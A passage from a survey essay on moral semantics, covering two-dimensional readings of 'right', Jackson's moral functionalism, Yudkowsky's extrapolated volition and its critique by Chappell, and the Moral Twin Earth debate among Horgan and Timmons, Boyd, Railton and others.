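|---|---|---|
| o considered as actual | High | Low |
| m considered as actual | Low | High |

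The rigidified reading uses the row for whichever world is actual. The flexible reading uses the diagonal from top left to bottom right, where the people in each outcome judge that outcome, so both outcomes score well. An agent that uses the rigidified reading but does not know which world is actual takes the weighted average of each column. If the agent's concept stood for F directly, the two rows would be the same.

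### Jackson's moral functionalism

Jackson made the main use of this framework in ethics. He holds that moral words get their meanings from their places in a theory that ordinary people implicitly accept, just as some philosophers think "pain" and "belief" get theirs from our everyday theory of the mind. This view is called moral functionalism, and the theory is folk morality. Jackson and Pettit, in *Moral Functionalism* (2023), divide it into three kinds of clause:

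- Input clauses connect nonmoral descriptions with moral ones. An example is that killing is typically wrong.
- Internal role clauses connect moral descriptions with each other. An example is that what is best is always permissible.
- Output clauses connect moral beliefs with behavior. An example is that people who believe they ought to stop eating meat tend to become vegetarians.

To define "right", we write folk morality as one long sentence T and replace each moral word in it with a variable. If "right" had the i-th place, the definition is:

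y is right if and only if there are properties p₁, …, pₙ that satisfy T(p₁, …, pₙ), and y has pᵢ.

In words, to be right is to have the property that fills the "rightness" place in folk morality. The part of the definition after "if and only if" contains no moral words. Jackson and Pettit argue that this explains why two actions alike in every nonmoral respect must also be alike morally.

The definition specifies the role rightness plays but not which property plays it. Jackson and Pettit say that philosophers work this out by comparing a theory such as utilitarianism with the clauses of folk morality and asking whether its implications are acceptable on reflection. This doesn't require experiments, unlike the chemistry of water. The answer may still be far from obvious, even though it follows from the meaning of the word. Jackson's response to Moore's open question, quoted in the critical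 article *Analytical Descriptivism Revisited* (2002), is to compare this with a long addition, whose result we can sensibly doubt because we may have made a mistake.

Our present folk morality contains clauses such as "killing is typically wrong", so giving everyone the pill would not make murder right by its standard. But present folk morality also has inconsistencies and attitudes we would be better off without. In a passage that Robinson quotes in *Moral Functionalism, Ethical Quasi-Relativism, and the Canberra Plan*, Jackson appeals instead to "mature folk morality", which is where folk morality will end up, or would end up, after debate and critical reflection.

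This again leaves open whose idealized views count. If each world's own mature folk morality settles what is right there, the people of m will make murder right. If ours settles it everywhere, murder in m is wrong, but it would still have been right if we had turned out to be like them. Robinson points out that debate might also end in a "bogus" mature folk morality. Jackson then has to say which ways of changing people's minds are legitimate and show that ordinary people are already committed to them. Williamson (2001) objects in *Ethics, supervenience and Ramsey sentences* that the definition assumes only one set of properties satisfies folk morality. If folk morality is so undemanding that some set is sure to satisfy it, several might.

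### Chappell's argument against synthetic naturalism

Chappell's objection to treating "good" as rigid is part of a longer argument in *Against Synthetic Ethical Naturalism*, which uses the two-dimensional framework. Chappell concludes that a naturalist who believes in moral facts must think they follow from the meanings of moral words. The argument goes like this:

1. If "good" works like "water", there is a possible world where what is good depends on whether we consider the world as actual or as counterfactual.
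2. This is absurd, so the primary and secondary intensions of "good" must be the same.
3. Suppose X describes a situation in complete nonmoral detail and A is the right thing to do in it. Since situations that are alike in all nonmoral respects are alike morally, "If X, then A is right" is true in every world considered as counterfactual.
4. By step 2, it is also true in every world considered as actual, so we could in principle know it without finding out which world is actual.

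The argument depends on step 2, which Chappell supports only by calling the alternative absurd. On the rigidified reading, the primary and secondary intensions do differ, with the uncomfortable result that the murders in m are bad if m is merely something that might have happened and good if m turns out to be our world. The flexible reading avoids this difference only because it makes the murders good in both cases. On the property reading, if "good" stands for F directly, the murders are bad in both cases and step 2 is satisfied.

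Chappell's principle is that whatever plays the good-making role in a world is good there. If playing that role meant attracting the endorsement of idealized people, the murders in m would be good. Anyone who accepts the principle but denies that the murders are good must therefore deny that attracting endorsement is the good-making role. This conclusion is stronger than the one Chappell drew in 2006, but close to what Chappell later said against Eliezer Yudkowsky.

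### Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky, who works on AI safety, set out his theory of "right" in a 2008 blog post, *The Meaning of Right*. He compares "right" with "sexy". We can treat "sexy" as a function with two inputs, an admirer and the person admired, so that the result changes with the admirer. Or we can fix one particular standard, so that the only input is the person admired. Yudkowsky treats "right" in the second way. On his view, what is right depends on whether a child lived, whether people are happy and in control of their lives, whether there was justice, and many other things, but not on who is judging. If someone slipped him a pill that made him want to kill people, he might kill them, but it would not be right.

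He thinks nobody can write this function down, because it is too large and people do not know their own minds well enough. The function covers what he values now and the arguments that would change his mind if he heard them. His present values therefore approximate the ones he would have after hearing every argument.

Arbital calls this theory extrapolated volition. (Coherent extrapolated volition is a related proposal for what a very advanced AI should be built to do.) In Arbital's simplest example, a friend asks you for orange juice, but you only have lemonade. You bring the lemonade because she would want it if she knew there was no orange juice. Yudkowsky extrapolates what a person would decide if they knew more, had considered more arguments, and understood themselves better, perhaps with more self-control as well. The procedure must also exclude anything that changes a person's mind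 without giving them a reason, such as a pattern of pixels that hacks the brain, and it uses the person's own standards for what counts as a valid argument to do this.

According to Arbital, "right" stands for a logical constant for each person at each moment, the result of extrapolating that person's mind. The constant does not change when we imagine the person with a different mind. We may be unsure what it is, but we can get evidence about it. If a trustworthy and sufficiently intelligent AI told you that you would oppose eating cows after thinking about it for a while, that would be evidence about whether eating cows is right.

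This is the rigidified reading, except that it refers to one person at one moment instead of everyone in the actual world. Because that reference is fixed, the theory gives the right answer about a pill that someone might take. Some passages in *The Meaning of Right* sound more like the property reading, especially the list of questions about children and happiness. The two readings would rank every outcome the same way for anyone who knew how the extrapolation came out. A person who is unsure of the result has to average over the possibilities, which is why the AI's report matters.

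Arbital compares rightness to the number of apples on a table. There can be six apples even though none of them has a tag with a six on it. A pill that made you see seven would not change how many there are. If human brains had developed differently, they might have computed something other than a count, but there would still have been six apples.

This shows that a fact can be objective even though it takes a mind to notice it. It gives less support to the claim that rightness is such a fact. Mathematicians can define counting without describing anyone's brain, and people who count carefully get the same number. But nobody has defined the function for rightness without referring to somebody's mind, and careful people might end up with different functions.

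### Chappell's diagnosis

Many readers found the theory hard to classify, and some suspected it was relativism. Chappell proposed clarifying it by separating what "right" means from what gives it that meaning. On this interpretation, "right" means roughly "promotes X, Y and Z", where these are things like love and friendship. It means this because the speaker, suitably idealized, would desire those things. The subjective part of the theory then belongs to metasemantics, the theory of what makes a word stand for what it does, not to the meaning of "right" itself.

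A killer with different fundamental desires who says murder is right speaks a slightly different language from ours, and his statement is true in that language. Our own statement that murder would be wrong even if we wanted it is also true. Chappell saw some advantages in this view. It gives us no reason to create new desires just to satisfy them, it fits ordinary moral judgments better than the view that "right" means "what I want", and it fits a scientific view of the world. But Chappell thought it moved the problems of relativism elsewhere without solving them, and raised three objections.

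Suppose Bob opposes abortion and Jane supports it, and no further information or argument would change either one's mind. They clearly seem to disagree about what is right. But if each person's idealized desires determine what "right" refers to when that person uses it, Bob and Jane are referring to different things and talking past each other. *A Defense of Naive Metaethics* similarly objects to definitions of "should" that list everything a person values, because saying that people with different lists merely disagree about a definition hides their disagreement about what is important.

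Yudkowsky replies that such cases may be rare among humans, because people share most of their psychology. When two people argue, each relies on an approximation of what they would believe after learning every fact and thinking for a million years, and those eventual beliefs may be much closer than their current ones. He admits that no argument would move every possible mind. An AI that wanted only paperclips would not be mistaken about what is right, because it would not be asking that question. Chappell's objection concerns people who would still disagree after the million years, so the reply gives a reason to expect few such cases but does not explain them.

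Jackson and Pettit accept the same drawback. They say that if mature folk morality turns out not to be a single theory, some apparent moral disagreements will be merely verbal. They add that every theory of moral language must leave open whether two people mean the same thing by "right". This is true, but some theories make it much easier than others for people with different fundamental values to mean the same thing.

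Robinson argues that people can still disagree even if their meanings differ. In his example, one person holds that assisted voluntary euthanasia is always wrong because human life is sacrosanct, and another holds that it is often right because it respects autonomy and reduces suffering. Robinson thinks both statements may be true as each speaker understands them, but he still counts the dispute as a kind of disagreement, unlike a quarrel between two people who use "football" for different games. This fits how such disputes feel, but it gives up the idea Chappell wanted to keep, that at most one of the speakers is right.

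**Infallibility.** If my idealized desires determine what my word "right" refers to, I can know without investigation that my fundamental values are right. Chappell finds this implausible, because I can sensibly wonder whether even my best-informed values are right.

Yudkowsky says that nothing in his theory makes anyone infallible, since people often act against what the function recommends and have not heard all the arguments. They can also be wrong about what their fundamental values are. Chappell grants this but replies that it misses the point, because the theory still implies that people could never be wrong to think their fundamental values, whatever they are, are the right ones. Someone who stipulates that a certain stick is one meter long has the same sort of knowledge, and nobody minds, because it matters little which length we call a meter. But a person who asks whether his deepest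 values are right seems to want more than a fact about how he uses a word.

Chappell's last objection is that, in an objective theory of ethics, preferences should not even determine which property "right" refers to. The objection applies to the rigidified reading and to any version of the property reading in which endorsement picks out F.

Defenders such as Yudkowsky answer that nothing outside humanity could be the source of human morality. He argues that evolution explains where it came from, and that if a great light in the sky told us to value pain, we would still have to decide for ourselves whether to obey. Chappell responds that if there is no standard independent of our desires, we should conclude that nothing is really right or wrong, rather than give "right" a new meaning. The two sides disagree about what makes a word a moral one, and extrapolating a person's values further would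 not settle that.

### Is the theory about language?

Yudkowsky denied that he was offering a theory of rigid designation, or any theory about words. He wrote that someone who hears "numbers" and thinks of geometry has attached the sound to a different subject and has not said anything false. He cared about the logical fact that if three people find a pie, fairness is a third for each of them, and not about the word "fair".

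This is partly a misunderstanding, because one speaker's word can be rigid even if other people use it for something else. Chappell explained that rigidity was needed only to show how desires could fix what "right" refers to without being part of what it refers to. Yudkowsky said this sounded good, but he wanted to put it without mentioning reference, which he thought needed explaining too. He preferred to say that there is a story about how moral concepts came to have the power to move us.

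Yudkowsky is right that a claim about a logical function is not a claim about English. But anyone who wants to discuss a logical function, or build a machine that computes it, has to specify which of the countless functions they mean. Yudkowsky specifies his as the one that a certain human brain approximates. A different brain would have led him to a different function, and Chappell's objections apply to that dependence whether or not anyone describes it in terms of reference.

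## The Moral Twin Earth argument against naturalist reference

If a different brain would have led Yudkowsky to a different function, a planet full of people with such brains would use "right" to refer to something else. Yet if we met them, we would probably argue with them about what is right. In the early 1990s, Horgan and Timmons used this kind of case to argue against naturalists who think "good" gets its referent much as "water" does, chiefly Richard Boyd. They later applied the argument to Railton.

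### Causal regulation

In *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step* (1996), Horgan and Timmons quote the general theory of reference that Boyd starts from. Roughly, a term refers to a kind or property k if there are causal mechanisms that tend, over time, to make what people say with the term approximately true of k. These mechanisms include recognizing k at least in easy cases, passing on roughly true beliefs about it, and deferring to experts. Boyd says that k then regulates the use of the term. If miners start calling pyrite gold, for example, buyers and assayers will eventually correct them. Through such corrections, the element gold regulates the use of "gold", so the word refers to it.

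The same could happen with "good". If a practice that people call good keeps making them sick or miserable, they may eventually stop calling it good, much as Lonnie's experience taught him to want clear drinks. A property such as meeting human needs could then regulate the word even if nobody had ever identified that property with goodness. Horgan and Timmons sum up the view in two theses:

- **Causal regulation thesis:** every moral term has exactly one property that causally regulates how people use it, and that property is a natural one.
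- **Causal semantic naturalism:** every moral term is a rigid designator, and what it stands for is the one natural property that regulates its use in this way.

The causal regulation thesis is only about what influences speakers. Causal semantic naturalism adds that this influence determines what "good" refers to. The description "the property that regulates our use of 'good'" then fixes the word's reference. Speakers can use the word without knowing which property this is, so Moore's questions can stay open for them.

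Geirsson (2003), in *Moral Twin Earth*, objects that Horgan and Timmons describe a single property as regulating a word, while Boyd describes a cluster of properties as doing so together. This makes little difference to Horgan and Timmons's argument, because they could describe two communities whose words are regulated by different clusters. But Geirsson also doubts Boyd's theory. Suppose explorers find reptiles that look exactly like tigers. Geirsson argues that if an animal's look regulates our use of "tiger", Boyd has to count the reptiles as tigers.

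Boyd could reply that zoologists help to regulate the word too, and they go by more than looks. It is less clear who the equivalent experts would be for "good". Children learn the word largely from what adults praise, so approval may regulate it more closely than any property of the things people approve of.

### The argument

Horgan and Timmons ask us to imagine Moral Twin Earth, a planet much like ours whose people speak a language that sounds like English. Their argument runs as follows:

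1. People on Moral Twin Earth use "good" and "right" in the same practical role as we do. They evaluate actions, people and institutions with these words, and usually give great weight to what they judge to be right when they decide what to do.
2. Different natural properties regulate the words on the two planets. On Earth they are properties that a consequentialist theory describes, which have to do with the results of actions. On Moral Twin Earth they are properties that a deontological theory describes, which have to do with duties and with limits on how we may treat people.
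3. If causal semantic naturalism is true, the words therefore refer to different properties on the two planets.
4. If they refer to different properties, an Earthling who calls an action right and a Twin Earthling who says it is not right do not disagree. Both may be speaking the truth.
5. But they do disagree.
6. So causal semantic naturalism is false.

The evidence for the fifth step is a contrast with Putnam's Twin Earth. It would seem silly to argue with the people there about what water is, because their word "water" means something different from ours. If moral words worked the same way, it should also seem silly to argue with people on Moral Twin Earth about morality. According to Horgan and Timmons, those people instead seem to us to have different moral beliefs from ours.

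They call a theory of meaning chauvinistic if it ties a word so closely to one group's use of it that real disagreements with outsiders count as misunderstandings. They treat our intuitions about such cases, like native speakers' judgments about grammar, as evidence that could be overturned but is often very strong. They conclude that philosophers should give up moral realism. *Good on Twin Earth* (2014) defends the view that moral judgments are true or false without giving analytic definitions of moral words, and calls the argument a serious challenge but ultimately mistaken.

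The two planets have to be alike enough for us to recognize the other planet's morality as morality, yet different enough for their moral words to refer to different things. Elliott and Isserow say in *Moral Kombat* that it is not obvious that both conditions can hold. If people on the other planet called an action permissible only when it involved going to the gym, we would conclude that they were talking about exercise. If they used the word almost exactly as we do, a single property might fit both uses best. Still, consequentialists and deontologists on Earth agree about most everyday actions and argue bitterly about a few others, so a planet between these extremes seems possible.

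### Twins for Railton

Railton does not hold causal semantic naturalism, so Horgan and Timmons adapt the argument. They start from a 1993 paper in which Railton considers giving a term such as "rational" a "job description" made up of everything the term does in our thinking, feeling and acting. The term would then refer to whatever natural property fills the job. Railton suspects that "rational", unlike "water", would not be rigid, so a different property could fill the job in other circumstances.

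Horgan and Timmons extend this proposal to "good" and "right", and argue that Railton has to choose between two bad options. If the job description includes only platitudes, such as that right actions contribute in some way to human flourishing, too many properties will fit it. If it includes the whole moral theory that humans would accept after ideal reflection, the description is chauvinistic. Giving up rigidity does not remove the chauvinism, because whatever property the word picks out still has to fit the humans' theory.

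To support the charge of chauvinism, Horgan and Timmons suppose that after ideal reflection all humans would become consequentialists and all Martians deontologists. They do not believe that humans would all agree, but they grant it for the sake of argument. Horgan and Timmons think the two species would surely translate each other's moral words and debate morality if they met, learned each other's languages and began to live and trade together.

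Franco (2023), in *Como um cognitivista moral pode aceitar o experimento de pensamento da Terra*, applies the argument to Railton's account of idealized selves. Here it matters whether we are discussing what is good for a person or what is right. Suppose Twin Lonnie's constitution is so different that his idealized self would want him to want milk. People on both planets can agree that clear fluids are good for Lonnie and milk is good for Twin Lonnie, because Railton already makes a person's good depend on what that person is like.

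Rightness is harder. Suppose that fully informed and impartial Earthlings would approve of pushing one man in front of a runaway trolley to save five others, and that fully informed and impartial Twin Earthlings, who have a different psychology, would not. The two sides discuss a case that has just happened on Moral Twin Earth. The Earthling says that pushing the man was right, and the Twin Earthling says that it was not. Whether they disagree depends on how we read Railton's standard:

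| Reading | What "right" refers to | Do they disagree? |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible | On both planets, what idealized people would approve of in the place where the action happens | Yes, and the Earthling is mistaken |
| Rigidified | On each planet, what that planet's own idealized people would approve of | No |
| Property | On each planet, the property that underlies the approval of its own idealized people | No |

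The argument therefore counts equally against the rigidified and property readings. On the flexible reading, the disagreement remains but is about the psychology of the people on Moral Twin Earth. An Earthling who learned enough about them would have to agree with whatever their idealized selves approved of, even if it was the murder of children.

Sean Holland extended the Moral Twin Earth argument to theories that define value by people's responses, roughly as one might define red by how things look to us. Gert (2006), in *Problems for moral twin earth arguments*, replies that Holland's argument works only against theories that define moral value directly by such responses. It does not work against theories that use the responses to define more basic notions, such as harm and benefit, and then build a moral theory from those notions.

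Railton's account has roughly this structure, since he starts with what is good for each person and defines rightness in terms of it. But people on the two planets could agree completely about who would benefit and who would suffer, and still disagree about whether benefits to five people can outweigh harm to one. If the meaning of "right" includes the consequentialist answer, the Twin Earthlings are not talking about rightness, and the account is chauvinistic again. If it does not, something else has to settle what "right" refers to.

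Franco suggests that Railton could accept the objection and give up naturalist realism while still holding that moral judgments are true or false. She thinks he could adopt the position of Derek Parfit, who rejected both moral realism and antirealism, and she reports that Railton has recently moved in this direction.

### Intuitions about an imagined language

In *The Metaethical Insignificance of Moral Twin Earth*, Dowell (2014) grants that people have the intuition of disagreement but denies that it is evidence of what moral words mean. Putnam asks English speakers whether their word "water" applies to an unfamiliar liquid, whereas Horgan and Timmons ask them whether a word in a language they do not speak means the same as one of their own. Someone can be fully competent with the English word "right" without being able to answer that question about translation.

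Dowell supports this with evidence about how children learn words. The average child knows about 60,000 words by the end of high school and learns many from a single encounter. A blind child may know water only from bathtubs and cups and recognize it by its taste and feel. A sighted child who lives by the sea recognizes it in other ways. Both can talk about water with everyone else, although each child's way of recognizing it might fail in the other's surroundings. Children learn moral words early too, and Dowell finds it implausible that they must first acquire the skills of a linguist deciphering an unknown language.

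She adds that a naturalist could adopt the philosopher Ruth Millikan's theory of meaning, which explains what a signal stands for by what has kept it in use. Beavers slap the water with their tails to signal danger, and other beavers take cover. Most slaps are false alarms, but a slap still stands for danger, because taking cover is useful only when there is danger. If moral words work like this, what they refer to depends on a history that speakers need not know, so the feeling that we disagree with Twin Earthlings could be wrong.

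Horgan and Timmons give a general defense of the intuitions that Franco describes as an inference to the best explanation. People who are competent with moral words presumably have some intuitive grasp of how those words work, which would explain why they judge the case as they do. Jorn Sonderholm tried to debunk the intuitions by offering a competing explanation that Boyd could accept. Horgan and Timmons (2015), in *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*, reply that their own explanation, on which the intuitions can be trusted, is still better.

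Our judgment about Moral Twin Earth has competing explanations. In ordinary life, when people use a word to praise, blame and decide what to do, we can nearly always translate it as "right" or "good". We may carry this habit over to Moral Twin Earth, where Horgan and Timmons have stipulated that something different regulates the word. Dowell's position is stronger than she needs, though. Even if ordinary speakers are poor judges of translation, their judgments may still be some evidence.

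Her objection also does not apply to disagreements within our own language. Horgan and Timmons quote Putnam on his dispute with the philosopher Robert Nozick, who thought that all government spending on welfare was morally impermissible. They doubt that further reflection would have led the two men to agree. If different properties regulated each man's moral words, causal semantic naturalism would imply that they were talking past each other. But Boyd can answer that a word's referent depends on how a whole community uses it over time, so one property regulated the word for both men.

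In *Moral Language and Moral Discovery*, Muñoz gives another argument that stays within one language. We can wonder whether there are kinds of value that nobody has encountered yet. But if "good" refers only to what has regulated our use of it, Muñoz argues, then something we have never had causal contact with could not be a new kind of good, and any competent speaker could rule it out in advance.

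A naturalist might point out that newly discovered metals were metals before anyone came across them. Muñoz replies that new metals share features such as hardness and conductivity with familiar ones, whereas pleasure and equality may have no natural features in common. This reply fails if they do share one, and Railton could say that both are good for people because both satisfy people's interests.

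### Experiments on "water"

Horgan and Timmons rely on a contrast between "good" and "water", so it matters whether people react to Putnam's story as he expected. Tobia, Newman and Knobe tested this in *Water is and is not H2O*. They recruited 600 people online and gave each a story about a liquid, a metal or an animal on Twin Earth that differed in its underlying nature from water, gold or tigers. It looked and behaved just like the familiar kind in only half the stories. They took those stories from another researcher's study so that they could not tailor the wording to their hypothesis.

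Participants then chose among three statements. One was that the liquid is water, another was that it is not, and a third was that there is a sense in which it is water but also a sense in which it is ultimately "not truly water at all". The researchers analyzed the answers of the 391 people who passed two comprehension checks. When the superficial features were the same, the answers were:

| | In one sense yes, in another no | Yes | No |
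|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 54% | 21% | 25% |
| Gold | 68% | 6% | 26% |
| Tigers | 42% | 21% | 37% |

So only a quarter of people gave Putnam's answer about water. When the superficial features also differed, between 69% and 81% said the thing was not a member of the kind.

In another experiment, 182 people rated two statements separately on a scale from 1 to 7: that there is a sense in which the thing belongs to the kind, and that there is a sense in which it does not. When the superficial features matched, the average ratings were 4.73 and 4.39, both above the midpoint of 4. When the features differed, the averages were 2.92 and 5.48.

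Context also changed people's answers. In an experiment with 456 people, some read that a university science department had to supply students with water for a practical test, and others read that a town restricted the creation of home pools of water. The researchers told similar stories about gold and tigers. People were more willing to count the substance or animal as water, gold or a tiger in the legal setting than in the scientific one. The researchers found the same effect with genetically modified salmon in an online sample of 150 people and in 193 graduate students, mostly from Harvard, Princeton, Stanford and Yale.

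Tobia and colleagues conclude that people have two criteria for belonging to a natural kind, one based on superficial features and the other on underlying causes, and that context affects which one they use. The averages of 4.73 and 4.39 are weaker evidence for this than the choices among three statements, because they are close to the midpoint and might partly reflect disagreement between participants.

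The results undermine the assumption that people share a clear intuition that the liquid is not water. They weaken the Moral Twin Earth argument less, because nobody asked the participants whether Earthlings and Twin Earthlings would disagree about water. A person who thinks XYZ is water in one sense and not in another might still think it pointless to argue with Twin Earthlings about whether it is water. To test the contrast Horgan and Timmons describe, researchers would need to ask the same people about disagreement in both the moral case and the water case.

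### Disagreement without a shared referent

Even if Earthlings and Twin Earthlings disagree, their moral words may refer to different properties. Geirsson reports both intuitions. He says that Horgan and Timmons conflate what words refer to with whether people disagree, and that they need an argument for the claim that people cannot disagree morally if their moral words refer to different properties.

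According to Sinhababu's *One-Person Moral Twin Earth Cases*, David Copp and David Merli offer one possible account of the disagreement by distinguishing moral judgments from overall judgments about what to do. An Earthling and a Twin Earthling standing on a bridge above the trolley might both be right in their moral judgments, each in their own language, but they cannot both get their way about whether to push the man. Horgan and Timmons (2000), in *Copping out on moral twin earth*, respond that Copp's attempts to escape their argument only make the naturalist's difficulties more obvious. The proposal explains conflicts over decisions well, but it seems less suited to an argument about whether a ruler who died centuries ago acted wrongly, since neither side has anything to decide.

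Elliott and Isserow argue that people can have conflicting beliefs even when their words differ in meaning and both are speaking the truth. In one of their examples, Kano, from another world, seems to say that it is fine to torture conscious beings for fun. Sonya, from Earth, is horrified, but later discovers that in his language "conscious" means "able to speak". They have misunderstood each other, but they still disagree, because Kano thinks it is permissible to torture conscious beings that can speak and Sonya does not.

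Elliott and Isserow then apply this to moral words. Sonya says giving to charity is obligatory, and Kano says it is not. Suppose "obligatory" refers to different properties in their languages, so that both statements are true. Sonya presumably also believes that there are usually especially weighty reasons to give to charity, apart from any benefit to oneself, and Kano denies this. They therefore disagree about reasons, even though their statements about obligation are compatible. Elliott and Isserow are defending naturalists like Jackson, who define moral words by their place in folk morality, but they say other naturalists can use some of their reply.

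The reply requires "reason" and "ought, all things considered" to mean the same on both planets. If a naturalist applies the causal theory to these words as well, Horgan and Timmons can imagine that different properties regulate them on each planet, and the same problem arises. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) considers a visitor to Moral Twin Earth who knows everything about what is normative in our sense and in the Twin Earthlings' sense. The visitor still has to decide which of the two to consult. If that is a real question, the visitor cannot answer it just by knowing what every evaluative word refers to.

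*Biting the Bullet on Moral Twin Earth* (2014) discusses a more direct response from other critics, who advise naturalists to accept that the two sides do not disagree, whatever our intuitions. This response is consistent, but naturalists who adopt it lose one of the advantages they hoped for, an explanation of how people with very different moral views can be arguing about the same thing.

### One-person cases

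Sinhababu uses cases with only one speaker to try to avoid these disputes about disagreement. In Alien Nurse, you are an astronaut who wakes up in a hospital on another planet after a crash. The nurse does not yet know whether you come from C-Earth or D-Earth, two nearly identical planets whose inhabitants have never heard of each other. She asks whether it would be right to push a man off a bridge to stop a trolley that will otherwise kill five people, and you answer that it would clearly be wrong.

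The nurse tells you that people on D-Earth would agree, because treating others as ends in themselves regulates their moral concepts. On C-Earth, aggregate happiness regulates moral concepts, and people there think you should push. Investigators then find that your ship came from C-Earth, so the crash must have scrambled your moral judgment. Sinhababu asks whether this discovery settles that it is right to push the man, and thinks the natural answer is no, although the discovery would settle it if the causal theory were true of moral concepts.

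He contrasts this with "water". If you thought water was H₂O, then learned that a head injury had scrambled your scientific beliefs and that XYZ regulated your own community's use of the word, you would accept that water is XYZ. Likewise, if you remembered your friend Ben as short, then learned that the man you had always called Ben was tall, you would accept that Ben is tall. The experiments by Tobia and colleagues do not weaken this contrast much, because Sinhababu's XYZ both looks like water and fills the lakes of your home planet. People would therefore have reason to call it water by either criterion.

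This avoids Dowell's objection, since you apply your own word to an action without comparing it with anyone else's. Sinhababu adds that the question would also remain open if the nurse instead told you what moral concepts have tracked while serving the function that kept them in use, which is what matters on Millikan's theory. Copp and Merli's distinction is also less useful here. You could say that pushing is morally right but that you don't care enough about morality to do it. Sinhababu thinks you would be giving up your moral belief too quickly, because facts about what regulates a word gave you no reason to change that belief.

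A utilitarian may not share the intuition, because she already thinks pushing is right. For her, Sinhababu replaces C-Earth with K-Earth, where "right" applies to killing strangers. Learning that you come from K-Earth would not persuade you that killing strangers is right.

Sinhababu's other case, Grim Arc, concerns the future of a planet like ours, where ideas about gender, class and race have strongly influenced moral judgments for most of history. You hope their influence is fading, but openly sexist and racist politicians start winning elections, and you wonder whether concern for everyone's happiness was only temporary. If gender, class and race were the strongest regulators of moral concepts across all of time, the causal theory would imply that sexism, classism and racism are right. Sinhababu says he would change his mind about water if he were proved wrong about what regulates "water",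 but a similar proof about moral concepts would not make him believe that racism is right.

Boyd could try to exclude these influences as distortions that keep people from tracking what is good. He would then need a way to tell regulation from distortion without already knowing which actions are right. Railton faces a similar problem in saying which changes to a person count as idealization.

Sinhababu's cases concern causal regulation, but the nurse could also report on idealized endorsement, telling you that the fully informed and impartial people of your planet would approve of pushing the man. This seems more relevant than the history of a word, because these people know everything you know and more, and reason without error. You might well reconsider. But if she told you that they would approve of killing strangers, you would probably conclude that something was wrong with them. That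 reaction is a problem both for the view that goodness consists in such people's approval and for the view that their approval fixes which property goodness is. A defender of either view could reply that we cannot really imagine fully informed, impartial people who favor killing strangers, and that we are picturing people who have missed something.

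## Theories on which moral words keep one referent across communities

The Moral Twin Earth argument is a problem for theories on which "right" refers to one property on Earth and another on Twin Earth, so some philosophers have looked for a theory on which it refers to the same property on both. A word is semantically stable if any two communities that use it in the same role refer to the same thing with it, even if they apply it to different things. If Putnam is right, "water" is not stable, because people on both planets use the word for what they drink, wash in and swim in, but refer to different liquids.

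Williams, in *Normative Reference Magnets*, states the idea exactly. Let W be a concept, R a role in thought and P a property:

Necessarily, if an agent has a concept W that plays role R, then W stands for P.

For moral wrongness, he assumes that R is a link to blame. Judging that an action is W makes a person blame whoever did it, unless the agent had an excuse, and judging that it is not W prevents blame. He provisionally takes P to be the property of violating Kant's categorical imperative, which a person does, roughly, by acting in a way that they could not will everyone to act. A utilitarian can substitute another property without affecting the argument.

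Williams imagines two countries. The citizens of Utilitas blame people for bringing about less pleasure than they could have, and the citizens of Kantopia blame people for doing what they could not will as a general law. If the thesis is true, people in both countries refer to violations of the categorical imperative, so the citizens of Utilitas are wrong about many actions. Williams offers an explanation for readers who believe that moral concepts are stable, but he does not try to show that they are. He says that other readers may treat the explanation as a reason to reject his theory of how concepts get their content.

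### Epistemic access

Väyrynen argues in *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth* that Boyd's causal theory can already answer Horgan and Timmons, because critics have overlooked part of it. For a word to refer to a property, Boyd requires a causal link between them that gives speakers epistemic access to the property, meaning that they can learn enough about it for their beliefs to become more accurate over time. So "good" refers to moral goodness only if at least some people are fairly good at discovering what is good and use the word accordingly. They can still make serious mistakes. Boyd thinks Newtonian physicists, for example, were talking about mass and energy even though they were badly wrong about space and time.

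According to Väyrynen, uses of "good" on the two planets might converge if people on both went on reasoning about morality without bias or lucky accidents. In that case, one property has probably regulated the word on both planets all along, and the two peoples had rival theories about it. Boyd interprets historical disputes about slavery and the divine right of kings in this way. If the same is true of Earthlings and Twin Earthlings, his theory implies that they disagree, as Horgan and Timmons think they do.

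If the two uses never converge, at least one people is failing to get closer to the truth about goodness. Väyrynen argues that the planets must then differ in one of the following ways, and that each makes it unclear whether they are talking about the same thing:

- "Good" plays a different practical role on one planet. But the similar role was the main reason to think the words had the same referent.
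- One people starts with too many false beliefs about goodness to learn more by reasoning from them. This is hard to imagine, because many actions on both planets maximize happiness and also respect people's rights, so the two peoples should agree about a lot from the start.
- One people uses methods that are unreliable for finding out what is good. They may then be reasoning reliably about some other property, which Väyrynen calls "quoodness".

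Väyrynen also considers the objection that both peoples might at first overlook some actions that are good by both planets' standards, and gradually learn to call them good. Each would be learning something about goodness, but they would still disagree about actions that meet only one standard. Väyrynen replies that this is another case in which the two uses fail to converge. Even where the peoples agree that an action is good, they disagree about whether it would still have been good if it had maximized happiness but failed the deontological test.

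Väyrynen's argument works better if the two uses converge. Suppose that after thousands of years of careful reasoning, people on one planet accept a consequentialist theory and people on the other accept a deontological one. Both groups still use "good" to praise, blame and decide what to do, and many readers will still feel that they disagree. If Väyrynen is right that we should not trust this feeling, Horgan and Timmons lose some of their evidence, but it does not follow that the two words have the same referent. He accepts that Boyd's theory allows them to have different referents, and he leaves open whether reference requires epistemic access. Boyd's theory therefore gives "good" the same referent only among people whose unbiased reasoning would lead them to the same conclusions.

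*The Intrapersonal Normative Twin Earth Argument* raises a problem for causal theories without relying on disagreement. It adapts Paul Boghossian's example of Peter, who moves from Earth to Putnam's Twin Earth. Peter sees a lake there, remembers one on Earth, and concludes that there is water in both. If the causes of his thoughts determine their content, he now has two concepts of water that he cannot tell apart. His conclusion then rests on a simple fallacy that he could not discover by examining his own thoughts.

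In the paper's next example, Simon moves between Earth and a planet where a different property regulates "ought". On a causal theory, he could decide on Earth that he ought to keep his promises and remember this on the other planet, but he could not use it to work out what he "ought" to do there without changing the subject. It seems more natural to say he has been thinking about one question all along. Väyrynen's argument could help only if one property regulated "ought" on both planets, which the example rules out.

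### Reference magnetism

Some properties may be easier to refer to than others. Every emerald anyone has examined is green, but it is also "grue", a word philosophers invented for things that are either green and first observed before some future time T, or blue and first observed after T. What people have said about emeralds so far fits both properties, so it does not settle which one "green" refers to. A common answer, called reference magnetism, is that greenness is more natural, or closer to the basic structure of the world, and that words tend to refer to such properties even if people's use fits others equally well.

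Billy Dunaway and Tristram McPherson apply reference magnetism to Moral Twin Earth. If rightness is much more fundamental than the properties that resemble it, "right" could refer to rightness on both planets even if each people's use of the word fits some other property slightly better. The two peoples would then disagree, and at least one would often be mistaken.

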